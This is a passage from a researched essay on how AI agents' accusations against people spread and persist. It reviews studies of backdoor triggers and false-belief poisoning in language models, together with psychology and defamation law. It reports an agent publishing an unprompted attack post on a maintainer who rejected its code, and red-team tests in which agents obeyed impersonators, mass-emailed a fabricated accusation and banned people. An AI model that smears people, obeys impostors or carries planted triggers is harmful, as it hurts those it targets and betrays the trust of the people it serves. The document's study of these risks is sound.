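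Each malicious document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random word fragments. Models trained on 250 of these documents wrote gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in a prompt, and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

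This result doesn't show that 250 pages would teach a model an accusation. The trigger served only to set off the behaviour, so training didn't have to override anything the models had already learned about it. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, which the researchers could measure by how unpredictable the text became. A model that had learned an accusation would have to produce it in answer to questions worded in many different ways and connect it with the right person. Souly and colleagues didn't test anything like this.

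A very rare name resembles a trigger in one way, since the model has almost no other text from which to learn what should come after it. The study therefore gives some reason to doubt that the size of a training set would protect a person with hundreds of hostile pages about them, but little reason to worry about three pages. Even a planted behaviour can fade. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect of a trigger that made a model switch from English to German.

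### Planting a false belief

Experiments that try to make models treat a false claim as true are closer to the case of a smear. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model write documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, as if a false claim were true. They then fine-tuned an already trained model on them, which means training it further on a smaller set of text. The main experiments used 40,000 such documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages for each claim. The 24 claims ranged from plausible false news to the idea that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

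The models usually learned the more plausible claims thoroughly. They used the claims in tasks that didn't mention them, and mostly maintained them when another model argued against them for four turns. Belief typically appeared after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) also used 10,000 documents for each of the 25 facts it implanted by training, and found that facts supplied in the prompt held up less well than trained ones when a user pushed back. An employer might therefore find it easier to talk an assistant out of something it has just read than something it learned in training.

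These numbers are far above anything a single post could generate, but they don't apply directly to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model is trained on most of its text. Half of the fine-tuning text in these experiments was about one claim, whereas an accusation would be a tiny fraction of pretraining data, which makes it harder to plant. But many of the test claims contradicted what the model had already learned, and a model has learned nothing about most private people. Slocum and colleagues found that the more plausible a model rated a claim beforehand, the easier it was to plant, so an ordinary-sounding accusation against a private person might need fewer documents.

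When the researchers rewrote the documents to cite respected institutions, invented ones or none, the models believed the claim about equally. How clearly and consistently the documents stated the claim mattered much more than the source. This suggests that a model may not discount an accusation made by an anonymous agent.

One result from Allen-Zhu and Li is slightly more hopeful. When they put a marker, similar to a website's name, in front of all the useful text, the models learned to prioritize that source, and the loss from junk data fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of two. If a developer keeps website names in the training text, a model might retain less from an unknown personal site than from a newspaper. But the experiment tested whether models could separate facts from junk, not true claims from false ones, so a model might treat a site full of detailed falsehoods as rich in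 facts.

### The story that outlasts the details

A model can retain a false story without retaining its figures. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) used real Facebook posts about Australia's bushfires of 2019 and 2020, which claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 of them over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose.

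The researchers trained versions of one model on the misleading posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text. They asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. The models trained on the misleading posts included claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, although most of the questions didn't mention arson. Only seven of the 15 gave the number of arrests as 183, and others gave it as 133, 18 or 13.

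A second experiment varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that used the phrase "arrests for arson" led models to assert such arrests in 58.3% of answers, even when the passages gave the correct number, 24. Passages that gave the wrong number but described the charges correctly never led models to assert arrests for arson. If the same holds for the Rathbun post, a model could easily lose the benchmark figures and keep the idea that Shambaugh is a gatekeeper.

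Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether a learned falsehood affects decisions. They trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, with 1,000 statements for each country. Then they set up a game in which a simple program had to pick a capital from eight cities, using only a model's answers to yes-or-no questions. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 95.8 to 100% of the time. But in the game the program picked it in only 2.7 to 21.3% of cases, depending on the model.

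The opposite also happened. Some models still preferred the correct capital when asked directly, yet their answers in the game led to the false one more often than before. So even if a chatbot gives a fair answer when a target asks about themselves, the target can't be sure that a recruitment tool built on the same model would treat them fairly. Capital cities are very different from job applications, and 1,000 statements is a large number, so the result is more a warning about this kind of check than a forecast.

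### Learning a claim from its denial

Many pages that repeat an accusation also include a denial. Shambaugh's rebuttal quotes the agent, and so do the news reports that take his side. If a model learns the quoted words but not the denial, a rebuttal could spread the accusation.

Slocum and colleagues found some evidence for this. They put a notice at the top of every training document, warning that the text was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version pointed out which parts were untrue. Both notices weakened belief in absurd claims but had little or no effect on plausible ones. Yet when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognised that they were false. The only reliable way to stop a model from learning the claim was to train it on conversations in which it was told to pretend the claim was true.

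Most accusations against a person are plausible, so a warning above a full copy of an attack may not help much. But in the test documents, only the notice denied the falsehood, and the rest of the text asserted it. A good rebuttal gives a different account throughout, so the corrected bushfire posts are a closer comparison. Tian and Rizoiu found that models trained on those posts asserted arson arrests in 3 of 36 answers, compared with 1 after neutral training and 15 after training on the misleading posts. With so few answers, the difference between 3 and 1 could easily be chance.

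*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes training models on falsehoods that are explicitly labeled and paired with corrections. This is compatible with Slocum and colleagues' result if most of the benefit comes from the correction rather than the label. The target of an accusation can't label a developer's data, but can write the correction. "The project had set this task aside for new programmers" gives a model something true to learn, while "I am not a gatekeeper" mostly gives it another sentence containing both Shambaugh and "gatekeeper".

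Timing may also matter. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, models trained first on false capitals in place of the true ones, and later on the true ones. They then gave the right answer at least 96.4% of the time when asked directly, but in the game the program picked the correct city only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Models that had the same later training without first seeing the false capitals reached 88.4% in the game. Models that saw false and true statements together from the beginning reached 82.7% after correction.

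Shambaugh replied within about a day, so any model that trains on the attack could also train on his answer or on reports of it. The situation of someone who finds an attack a year later may be closer to the first experiment, though probably only if the attack had been common enough for a model to learn. The first result is a reason to reply early, but it doesn't prove that a late reply fails, because it comes from three runs of one model, and other models in the study lost accuracy in the game after correction even without false training.

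### The chatbots that disliked Kevin Roose

Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, is the best-known person to complain of a bad reputation among chatbots. In *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, he recalls a two-hour conversation on Valentine's Day 2023 with Sydney, an alter ego of Bing's chatbot. Sydney tried to break up his marriage, and his original article about the conversation became famous.

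Kevin Roose described the aftermath of his Sydney conversation in "How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?" (2024). In the passage that Longreads quotes, he writes that for months readers sent him screenshots of chatbots that seemed oddly hostile when his name came up. More than a year after the conversation, a user asked a version of Meta's Llama 3, "How do you feel about Kevin Roose these days?" It replied with a rant several paragraphs long that ended, "I hate Kevin Roose." Roose's explanation is that AI systems had come to treat him as a threat. Since Meta's model had no connection to Bing, this explanation depends on what the systems had picked up from text about him.

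That is possible, and it fits the exposure studies, because the Sydney story led to an enormous amount of writing about one man. But the answers Roose received are weak evidence for it. Readers had a reason to send him only the strange ones. Nobody asked the same models the same question about other journalists, so there is no baseline. The wording of the question to Llama 3 also encouraged it to express feelings about him. A model that had learned only that Roose once had a famous quarrel with a chatbot could have made up the hatred to suit the question.

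Some of the hostile chatbots may also have been searching the web. *Sydney Bing Wikipedia Article*, a draft posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a case from the same month. On 9 February 2023 Marvin von Hagen published Bing's confidential instructions on Twitter. Five days later he asked Bing what it thought of him. It searched the web, found his tweet and called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". In a screenshot, Bing's answer would look much like the ones Roose's readers sent him, but the model had learned nothing about von Hagen in training. If an assistant gives a hostile answer about someone with only three pages written about them, it is much more likely to have just read one of those pages, as Bing did, than to have learned about the person in training.

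## Whether repetition makes a weak accusation credible

A search engine can list an accusation, and an assistant can repeat it, without anyone believing it. Credibility here means how much reason a reader has to believe a claim, which depends on who makes it, how they would know and what evidence they give. Visibility is the chance that someone sees the claim, and persistence is how long copies of it last. A post could be the top search result for a person's name for ten years without giving readers a good reason to believe it.

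People's confidence in a claim doesn't always match the evidence for it. If repetition makes readers more confident in an accusation without giving them new evidence, a weak accusation can hurt its target almost as much as a well-founded one.

### One sentence on its way to an employer

In the extract of the Rathbun post that Shambaugh reproduces, the agent asks whether to let "gatekeepers like Scott Shambaugh decide who gets to contribute based on prejudice". On the agent's blog, this question comes after the agent's complaint that its code was turned down because it is an AI. The wording in the last two rows below is hypothetical.

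| Where a reader meets it | What it has become | What the reader can tell about the source |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's blog | A rhetorical question at the end of a complaint | An AI agent with a grievance wrote it |
| A search snippet | The same words without the complaint | A title and a web address |
| An assistant's summary | "Shambaugh has faced criticism for gatekeeping and prejudice." | Perhaps a link |
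| A recruiter's notes | "Past complaints of discrimination" | Nothing |

Every row rests on the same evidence, one agent's guess about a stranger's motives. But the wording changes from a question to a statement, and from a single critic to "criticism" and then "complaints". The assistant's version would also be harder for Shambaugh to rebut than the original insult, because it is literally true that he has faced criticism.

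Something close to the third row already exists in the machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki, which makes the post sound like research.

### What repetition does to belief

People tend to rate repeated statements as truer than new ones, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, people read a list of statements whose truth they are unlikely to know. Later they rate how true the statements on a second list are, and researchers compare the ratings of those repeated from the first list with the ratings of new ones.

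Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies of whether repetition makes statements seem truer, with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the likelihood that small studies with weak results go unpublished, they estimated the effect at g = 0.37, which means repetition raises a statement's truth rating by a little over a third of a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement will outscore a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

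The effect is small, but it doesn't depend on the statement being true. It doesn't depend much on exact wording either. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between word-for-word repeats and paraphrases, so a content site's rewritten account of an attack can work as a repetition of it. *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026) reviews research in which the effect lasted a month, and other research in which it occurred even though the statement contradicted what people already knew.

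For comparison, *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a meta-analysis that found a credible source changes people's attitudes straight after they read a message by 0.35 to 0.42, depending on the method. The effects of repetition and source credibility are measured differently, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other. Still, repetition seems to matter about as much as the difference between a good source and a bad one, so a bot's poor reputation may not protect the people it accuses.

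The effect varies a lot with what people are doing when they first read a statement.

| Condition in the studies that Ye and colleagues pooled | Size of the effect (g) | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| People simply read the statements | 0.47 | 73 |
| People did an unrelated task with them | 0.42 | 213 |
| People judged whether each one was true | 0.10 | 78 |
| Nothing indicated whether a statement was true | 0.43 | 287 |
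| Something indicated that it was false | −0.18 | 40 |

When people judged truth from the start, the effect of repetition was so small that it may have been zero. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, also found no effect in people who concentrated on accuracy, even when they saw a lot of advertising. An employer who is seriously checking one finalist is probably concentrating on accuracy, but someone skimming search results on thirty applicants probably isn't.

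A general warning that some statements might be false made no reliable difference. The average effect of repetition was 0.34 with a warning before the first reading and 0.44 without one. The standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is a warning of this kind, so it may do little to stop a repeated accusation from sounding true.

Most of these studies used trivia and general knowledge, and nobody's job depended on the answer. The effect of repetition was only 0.17 for news headlines. It was 0.47 for claims such as opinions, but that average comes from 12 results. The effect for an accusation against a stranger could plausibly be similar to either.

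### Forgetting that a bot wrote it

Someone who knows that an aggrieved bot wrote the post can discount it, but may not keep doing so. During the Second World War, researchers showed American soldiers an army propaganda film and measured their opinions either five days or nine weeks later. The film had changed opinions more after nine weeks. Psychologists call such a delayed increase the sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people remember a message but stop connecting it with their reason for doubting it. In follow-up experiments, people could still recall the untrustworthy source, but it may no longer have come to mind along with the claim.

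In *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) pooled the research and found that the sleeper effect requires a message that is persuasive in itself and a reason for doubt strong enough to hold it back at first. Persuasion increased more over time among people who were able and willing to think about the message, and among those who learned about the source only after reading it. In one series of 17 experiments, the effect appeared mostly when the reason for doubt came last.

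A sleeper effect is more likely when people learn who made an accusation after they have read it. Someone who opens MJ Rathbun's blog learns almost at once that the author is an AI, but someone who reads an assistant's summary of a post might not hear until a week later that a bot wrote it.

The evidence for the classic effect isn't strong, however. A 1973 review concluded that it was so unreliable that researchers should give up on it. *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators* (Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento, 2017) reports that the groups given a reason for doubt were also small, typically about 27 people each.

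Their own experiments come closer to the case of an assistant. Across three experiments, weak arguments became more persuasive with time if people had been thinking about the credible source. In the first, 215 psychology students read advertisements for a made-up party in student elections. Some saw candidates who lacked credibility make strong arguments, and others saw credible candidates make weak ones, such as a promise to put cameras in the registrar's office so that students could check the queue from home. The students gave their opinion, answered questions that drew their attention to either the arguments or the candidates, and gave their opinion again about 45 minutes later. The third experiment used another topic and a delay of two weeks.

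An assistant's summary of a smear could likewise combine a weak accusation with a source the user trusts. A recruiter may remember that the assistant raised a concern but forget how little evidence supported it. This is an inference from student politics, and it applies only to recruiters who trust their assistant.

Source labels also lose influence over time. In *Source memory for advertisements*, people at first found product statements much less credible when a label said they came from advertising than when it named a trustworthy testing source, but the label had far less influence by the later test.

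Experiments disagree about how much knowing that a source is unreliable reduces the effect of repetition on belief. In *Reading is believing* (2011), which reports five experiments with undergraduates, repetition made statements more believable whether the source was reliable or unreliable. Ye and colleagues, who pooled studies of the effect, found that information about a source's reliability greatly reduced it. The strength of that information probably explains much of the difference. In some of the pooled studies, the source showed whether a statement was true; for example, everything a female voice said was false. Knowing that a bot wrote an accusation is a reason to suspect it but doesn't prove it false, so the 2011 result is probably the better guide to an agent's post.

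Time alone probably doesn't make a repeated claim more believable. *The Trajectory of Truth* points out that if people believed repeated statements because they had forgotten the source, the illusory truth effect should grow as memories fade. It didn't grow in the pooled results. The average effect was 0.46 when the test followed immediately and 0.25 when it came more than a week later, though that decline isn't reliable. A reader who sees an accusation only once will probably care less about it in a year, but may not if it appears every time they search for the name.

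### Corrections that wear off

*Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* found that warnings on fake news "help briefly, but bias returns with time". Its explanation is again that the warning and the story become separated in memory. It also notes that a friend may later send the same story without the warning. Attacks on people spread in the same way, since an archived copy of the agent's post, or a snippet from it, doesn't include a rebuttal on Shambaugh's blog.

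Psychologists call it continued influence when false information keeps affecting people's reasoning after a correction. *The continued influence effect and situation models* tests one explanation of how this happens. People build a mental picture of an event as they read about it. If they know early on that an informant is unreliable, they should take that into account as they form the picture. If they find out afterwards, they connect the knowledge less strongly to the picture they already have. If this explanation is right, readers who learn of the affair through Shambaugh's post are better protected than those who see the attack before his reply.

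The kind of correction also matters. In the pooled studies of repetition, simple labels made no reliable difference (0.04, from five results). Telling people, after they had finished reading, which statements were false reduced the effect of repetition most (−1.12, from seven results). Both numbers come from very few studies, but they suggest that a flag such as "disputed" above an accusation is a poor substitute for saying what is wrong with it.

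Albarracín and colleagues cite older experiments in which the sleeper effect disappeared when researchers reminded people of the source at the later test, or had named the source several times. The most useful rebuttal for an accused person may therefore be one that appears beside the accusation whenever anyone looks it up, including when an employer is making a decision about them.

### A quarter of the comments

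The only figure for how many readers the agent persuaded comes from its target, Shambaugh. A few days after the attack, he wrote that the post "has been effective" and that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent. Those comments generally appeared where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog. People who had read his own account or the whole GitHub discussion were less likely to side with it. He didn't think the agent's supporters were foolish, because the post was well written and checking every claim one reads takes an impossible amount of work.

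This fits the experiments on order, but Shambaugh's count was informal. He didn't publish a tally, a list of sites or a rule for deciding which comments sided with the agent. He saw only the comments that reached him, and he had an interest in the result. The people who linked to the agent's blog may also have sympathised with it already, in which case the link didn't cause the difference.

People who side with the agent also don't necessarily believe its accusations. Under Shambaugh's post, a commenter called John objected that the project should have rejected the code for its performance problems, not for who submitted it, and he considered such agents victims. Someone can object to the policy in this way without believing that Shambaugh is insecure or feels threatened by a machine.

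Shambaugh's estimate itself gained credibility after a single repetition. Another OpenClaw agent, Ember, wrote a comment that its owner added under the same post. Ember was on Shambaugh's side, but it turned his rough impression into "the 25% persuasion rate", which sounds like the result of a study.

### Copies that pass for witnesses

Repetition can be a good reason to believe an accusation. If three former colleagues independently describe the same misconduct, each account adds evidence, but if two of them are repeating what the third told them, there is only one witness. Circular confirmation happens when people or programs treat copies of one source as independent evidence.

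Suppose an employer thinks there is a 10% chance that an applicant bullies colleagues, and that an accusation is three times as likely to appear if it is true as if it is false. The odds that the applicant is a bully start at 1 to 9.

| What the employer finds | Odds that the accusation is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One accusation | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Three independent accusations | 27 to 9 | 75% |
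| One accusation and two copies of it | 3 to 9 | 25% |

An employer who treats the copies as independent witnesses ends up 75% confident in the accusation when the evidence supports only 25%. Those figures assume the post was three times as likely to appear if the accusation was true, which is generous for a post like MJ Rathbun's. The agent wrote it because its code request was closed, and it could have accused anyone who closed the request of the same insecurity. If the post was about as likely to appear whether or not the accusation was true, even the original should hardly change anyone's mind.

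Some psychologists have suggested that people believe repeated statements partly because they wrongly assume, without noticing, that different sources made them. Familiarity alone has much stronger support as an explanation. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025), a paper with four preregistered experiments, suggests that repetition may also make the source seem more credible. Someone who sees a site make the same accusation several times could then trust the site more.

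AI agents have made a similar mistake by treating agreement as independent confirmation. In Shapira, Wendler and colleagues' *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make OpenClaw agents misbehave. In one test, a researcher pretending to be the owner of two agents, Doug and Mira, emailed them to say that an impostor had taken over the owner's email and accounts on the chat service Discord. Both agents correctly refused to believe him. But they checked his story by asking whoever was using the Discord account whether they were the owner, and an impostor would also have said yes. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as further support, although both relied on the same account.

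An assistant that checks an accusation by searching for it could make the same mistake, because the models Schuster and colleagues tested were easily swayed by repeated text.

### The accusation against Haman Harasha

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether an agent would spread an accusation on request. After the two weeks were over, one researcher impersonated the owner of Ash, an agent running on the openly available model Kimi K2.5. She told Ash that a man named "Haman Harasha" was trying to harm its owner and all Jews. She instructed it to tell all its email contacts and ask other agents to write about him on Moltbook.

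Ash sent the email to its full mailing list and to others outside it. It also tried to post on Moltbook, and failed only because of an unrelated suspension. No real person was harmed, since the name is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain of the Book of Esther. Ash apparently neither recognised the name nor asked for evidence.

The experiment is good evidence that an agent can spread a fabricated accusation within minutes, but much weaker evidence that anyone believed it. Shapira and colleagues write in their summary that the man's reputation suffered among the agents and the public, but the reactions they describe are several researchers asking about the message and complaints about spam. Asking about it is roughly what Shambaugh hoped a human would do after finding the post about him. The accused is also better off when a known agent messages people who can easily reply than when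 strangers read a web page alone.

In another of their tests, the agent Ash went further and acted against named people. A researcher had persuaded Ash to keep a "constitution" in an online document that he could edit. He then added a table of "banned members" with invented reasons such as violence or privacy violations. When he asked Ash to enforce the bans, it removed people from the Discord server, including one of the paper's authors. Ash may have acted because of the order and not because the charges convinced it, but the effect on the people it removed was the same.

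Agents can pass on reasonable judgements about people too. Without being asked, Doug warned Mira that a researcher's requests followed a pattern of manipulation. Mira, which had been complying, decided to refuse her requests about files from then on. Doug was right, since the researcher was testing the agents. But Mira adopted Doug's view after a short exchange that didn't include the researcher, so a mistaken warning might have spread just as easily.

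### What employers' systems are known to do

Shambaugh raised the scenario of an HR department asking ChatGPT about him as a question about the future, and didn't report that it had happened. Employers' use of AI to filter applicants, however, is well documented. Fortune's *Robots screening robots* (2026) describes a career coach, Jeremy Schifeling, who teaches job seekers at more than 350 universities how to get past these systems. He calls the contest between applicants' AI and employers' AI "mutually assured destruction".

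A system that ranks CVs against a job description has no reason to look for a blog post about a candidate. The smear can affect an application only if the system has access to web search and a reason to look up names, or if a recruiter enters the name into a search engine or chatbot. People clearly do look up names this way sometimes, but there seems to be no reliable public count of how many screening tools search the web for applicants by name.

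No public account traces a hiring decision to an AI agent's smear. Shambaugh said the untrue parts of the post had not materially damaged his reputation. The closest case is a woman in Hill's reporting on slander sites who got job offers only after applying under her maiden name. In her case, humans wrote the accusations, and the readers were probably human too.

The lack of a documented case is not very reassuring, because applicants would struggle to find one. A rejected candidate seldom learns the real reason, and the recruiter may not remember where a bad impression came from. An employer also doesn't have to believe an accusation to act on it. An employer with two equally good candidates loses nothing by rejecting the one who raises a vague concern. In the calculation above, even a correct reading of the evidence leaves a 25% chance that the applicant is a bully, which many employers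 would consider too high.

### Whether being a machine discredits the author

There is a good case that readers will mostly dismiss posts like MJ Rathbun's. The author is visibly a program, it attacks people over minor matters, and readers are tired of machine-written text. When Ember commented on Shambaugh's blog, somebody replied that nobody was reading "this AI generated slop comment". Publicity also makes the attack less credible, since everyone who hears of it through the news hears about the bot first. As agents publish more accusations, each one should count for less.

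Shambaugh's experience supports much of this. The attack made him widely known as the victim of a rogue agent, and most of the comments he saw did not side with the agent. But visible machine authorship can't have been what protected him. Most of the agent's supporters were readers who came directly to its blog post, and they knew the author claimed to be an AI because the post is about a human refusing an AI's work. The context in his own account and on GitHub seems to have helped him more.

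The dental technician with six pages about her online has no such context to offer. Suppose an agent that handles bookings for a supplier publishes a post claiming that she falsifies records. No journalist covers it, so nobody hears about the bot before reading the accusation. The post needn't mention that a program wrote it, and an assistant that summarises it may leave out the author. Shambaugh could point to a public discussion and an account that had been active for 59 hours without a break, but she may have only her word that a machine made the claim up. Distrust of AI text could even hurt her if her carefully worded denial reads as though a chatbot wrote it.

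Repetition is less of a threat to her than to him in one respect, because hardly anyone will copy a post about a stranger. Most employers would see the accusation only once, so the illusory truth effect would not arise. They would still be judging a specific and plausible charge, with no reply beside it, about someone they had never met. The people most likely to see it repeatedly are those with a reason to keep looking her up, such as colleagues, clients and the few dental laboratories within driving distance that might hire her.

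## Removal at the source and claims for defamation

The simplest remedy for a smear is for whoever published it to delete it. If the agent's operator refuses or can't be identified, the target can ask the site's host to remove the page or sue for defamation. They can also sue an AI company whose assistant repeats the accusation. Shambaugh would struggle with all of these, partly because the agent mostly insulted him. Someone whom an agent falsely accused of a crime would have a stronger case.

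### Which sentences a court would consider

Adams (2026) lists Delaware's five elements of defamation in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a ruling on AI answers. The statement must be defamatory and refer to the plaintiff. Someone must "publish" it, which in law means communicating it to at least one other person. That person must understand it as defamatory, and it must cause injury. In the United States the plaintiff usually must also prove that the statement is false, while in England the defendant must prove that it is true.

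In Delaware, a defamation plaintiff doesn't have to show that anyone believed the statement. An accusation with little credibility can still be defamation, though the damages may be small.

The agent put Shambaugh's name in a title on the open web, so publication and identity would be easy to prove. The content would be harder, because American courts look for a statement that can be proved true or false. The Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that saying "I think" doesn't protect a speaker who implies a false fact. Insults and guesses based on facts the reader can see are generally safe. The passages below come from the extract Shambaugh reproduces.

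| Passage in the agent's post | Fact or opinion | Likely value in court |
|---|---|---|
| He closed the request because he had decided that AI agents "aren't welcome contributors" | Mostly fact | Low, because he did close it over who had sent it, under the project's policy |
| "He hid comments from other bots on the issue" | Fact | Low, because moderating a discussion is hardly disgraceful |
| The code "threatened him", so he "lashed out" | A guess at his motives, after the words "Here's what I think actually happened" | Low, because nobody can prove it either way |
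| He was protecting "his little fiefdom" | Insult | None |
| He decides who contributes "based on prejudice" | Opinion about conduct the post describes | Low, unless readers would take it to hint at other incidents |

In its second post, Rathbun drops the "I think" and attributes the rejection to someone being "threatened by AI", which is still a claim about a motive.

A retelling can give the target a stronger defamation claim than the original post does. If a recruiter's notes turned the post into "past complaints of discrimination", they would imply incidents that never happened. If an agent wrote that the dental technician falsified records, she would have a stronger claim than Shambaugh, because the records can show whether she did. Many states presume harm from a false charge of professional misconduct, although Tennessee, for one, requires proof of some injury.

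### An operator who never read the post

In the United States, a public figure suing for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person usually needs to prove only negligence. Shambaugh was probably a private person when the agent attacked him, and the publicity afterwards shouldn't change that. The Supreme Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that defendants can't create their own defence by making the plaintiff a public figure.

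The operator claims not to have read the post before it went up. If that is true, actual malice would be very hard to prove, because a person can't know that a sentence they haven't read is false. A negligence claim is more promising. The operator had told the agent to blog frequently, and Shambaugh quotes another short instruction, "respond how you want". But the agent had no known history of attacking people, and its instructions were mild.

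The operator's later conduct looks worse. The agent reported negative feedback after it had linked to its post, so the operator had a reason to read the post. Yet the agent kept running for six days, and the operator never explained why. Under an old common-law rule, people who knowingly leave defamatory material on property they control can be liable for its continued publication. A court could apply this rule to a website, but only if the material is defamatory.

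Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, uses the attack on Shambaugh as one of four test cases for a theory of who should pay when an agent causes harm. Yao, at Stanford, divides the incident into steps and compares each with a familiar legal relationship:

1. **The operator sets the task.** Telling an agent to fix bugs and blog about them resembles hiring an independent contractor. The client chooses the goal and the contractor chooses the method, so the client generally isn't liable for the method.
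2. **The agent writes the attack.** This resembles an employee who abandons the job to pursue private business, which lawyers call a "frolic". The employer's automatic liability ends there, and Yao would look to the developer for a design defect.
3. **The agent publishes without asking.** The issue is now why the system let it publish claims about a third party without a human's approval.

Yao would therefore put much of the responsibility on the developer or whoever deployed the system. The operator's share depends on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs. In Yao's example, permission to "send replies autonomously" doesn't cover made-up accusations. The operator's instruction "you respond, dont ask me" is similar, so it would count against the operator without excusing the developer.

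Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested this proposal against court decisions. It also fits the Rathbun case awkwardly. OpenClaw is free software and the operator switched between several companies' models, so it isn't obvious which developer Shambaugh would sue. Yao wants courts to reconstruct events from a full log of prompts and actions, and to hold missing records against whoever controlled the logging, but the most useful records in this case were presumably on the operator's own virtual machine. Yao also lists negligent misrepresentation among the relevant doctrines, but that doctrine protects people who rely on false information, and Shambaugh never relied on the post.

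In California, AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability merely by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, is sceptical of new statutes written for a particular technology and argues that the older, general rules of the common law can usually deal with AI. That may be right about fault, but neither technology-specific statutes nor the common law are of much use until the plaintiff has someone to sue.

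### Suing someone without a name

An American plaintiff can sue an unknown person as "John Doe" and then ask the court for subpoenas. Shambaugh expected to need two, but they could still lead only to a throwaway email address. He found some clues to the operator's location and demographic but kept them to himself because he didn't want a witch hunt.

Courts also protect anonymous speakers from plaintiffs who only want to expose them. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), the leading Delaware case, a town councillor tried to identify someone who had described him on a blog as paranoid and in mental decline. The state's Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must first try to notify the anonymous author and then produce enough evidence to survive a motion for summary judgment, except on matters such as actual malice that depend on knowing who the author is. The councillor lost because no reasonable reader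 would have taken the remarks as statements of fact.

Other states use different tests, but *Cahill* is an unfavorable precedent for Shambaugh. The blogger in that case called Cahill paranoid, which is very similar to the agent calling Shambaugh insecure. A court applying *Cahill* might dismiss Shambaugh's claim before he learned the operator's name.

The technician's false-records claim would probably pass such a test, since she could produce the records. She might not need a subpoena if the agent belonged to a supplier she could identify. Legal costs would be a bigger obstacle for her. Shambaugh warns that one person with a hundred agents could attack thousands of people, and each of them would need a lawyer to trace the same operator.

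### What a host has to do

A target can complain to the host without knowing who operates the agent. GitHub's rules forbid bullying and harassment, and its terms make the human who sets up a "machine account" responsible for what it does. GitHub can remove a page under these rules without deciding whether the page is defamatory. But a target generally can't force an American host to apply its own rules.

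Section 230, a 1996 US federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided, even after a complaint. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) discusses a court that denied a site this protection because it acted as a passive message board and didn't review its users' posts. Goldman calls the decision clearly wrong, because the law protects a host's choice to leave a post up as much as its choice to edit or remove one.

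A target who wins a defamation case against the author may still be unable to make the host remove the accusation. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer had obtained a judgment over defamatory reviews on Yelp, and the trial court ordered Yelp to delete them. California's Supreme Court overturned that part of the order by four votes to three. Three of the four judges in the majority relied on Section 230, and the fourth agreed with the result because Yelp hadn't been a party to the case. Many hosts will voluntarily act on a judgment, but a target can't count on it.

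European law gives hosts more reason to act. Under the Digital Services Act, a host must offer an easy way to report illegal content, process reports promptly and tell the complainant what it decided. A good report gives the exact address of the page and explains why the content is illegal. If a careful host could recognise the illegality from the report without a detailed legal examination, it is treated as knowing about the content and can lose its protection from liability if it does nothing.

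That works best for plain falsehoods. A host can't easily tell whether Shambaugh felt threatened by a piece of code, and whether that claim is illegal depends on national law. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2019, in a case against Facebook, that once a national court has found a post defamatory, it may order the host to remove identical copies and, within limits, versions with equivalent wording.

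The same court went further in *Russmedia*, decided on 2 December 2025. Somebody had posted an advertisement on a Romanian classifieds site, falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services and including her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The court held that the operator shared responsibility under the GDPR for the personal data in the advertisement. Before publication, it should have identified advertisements containing sensitive data and checked whether the advertiser was the person described. If the advertiser was someone else, it had to refuse the advertisement unless the person described had explicitly consented or another exception applied. The operator also had to take security measures against copying, and the usual protection for hosts didn't excuse a breach of these duties.

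If courts apply *Russmedia* broadly, hosts will have to stop some accusations before anyone reads them. The ruling probably wouldn't have stopped the Rathbun post, because "sensitive data" in the ruling means categories such as health, sex life and political opinions, and an accusation of gatekeeping doesn't fall into any of these. The court also relied on the site's own commercial use of its advertisements, and GitHub's role in hosting a user's website is different. A false claim on a classifieds site about someone's sexual conduct would be much closer to the case.

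### Suits over invented accusations

Most lawsuits against AI companies concern accusations that nobody had made before the system did. The main cases stood as follows in autumn 2026.

| Case | What the AI system claimed | Where the claim came from | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia | A radio host had embezzled money | Invented | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
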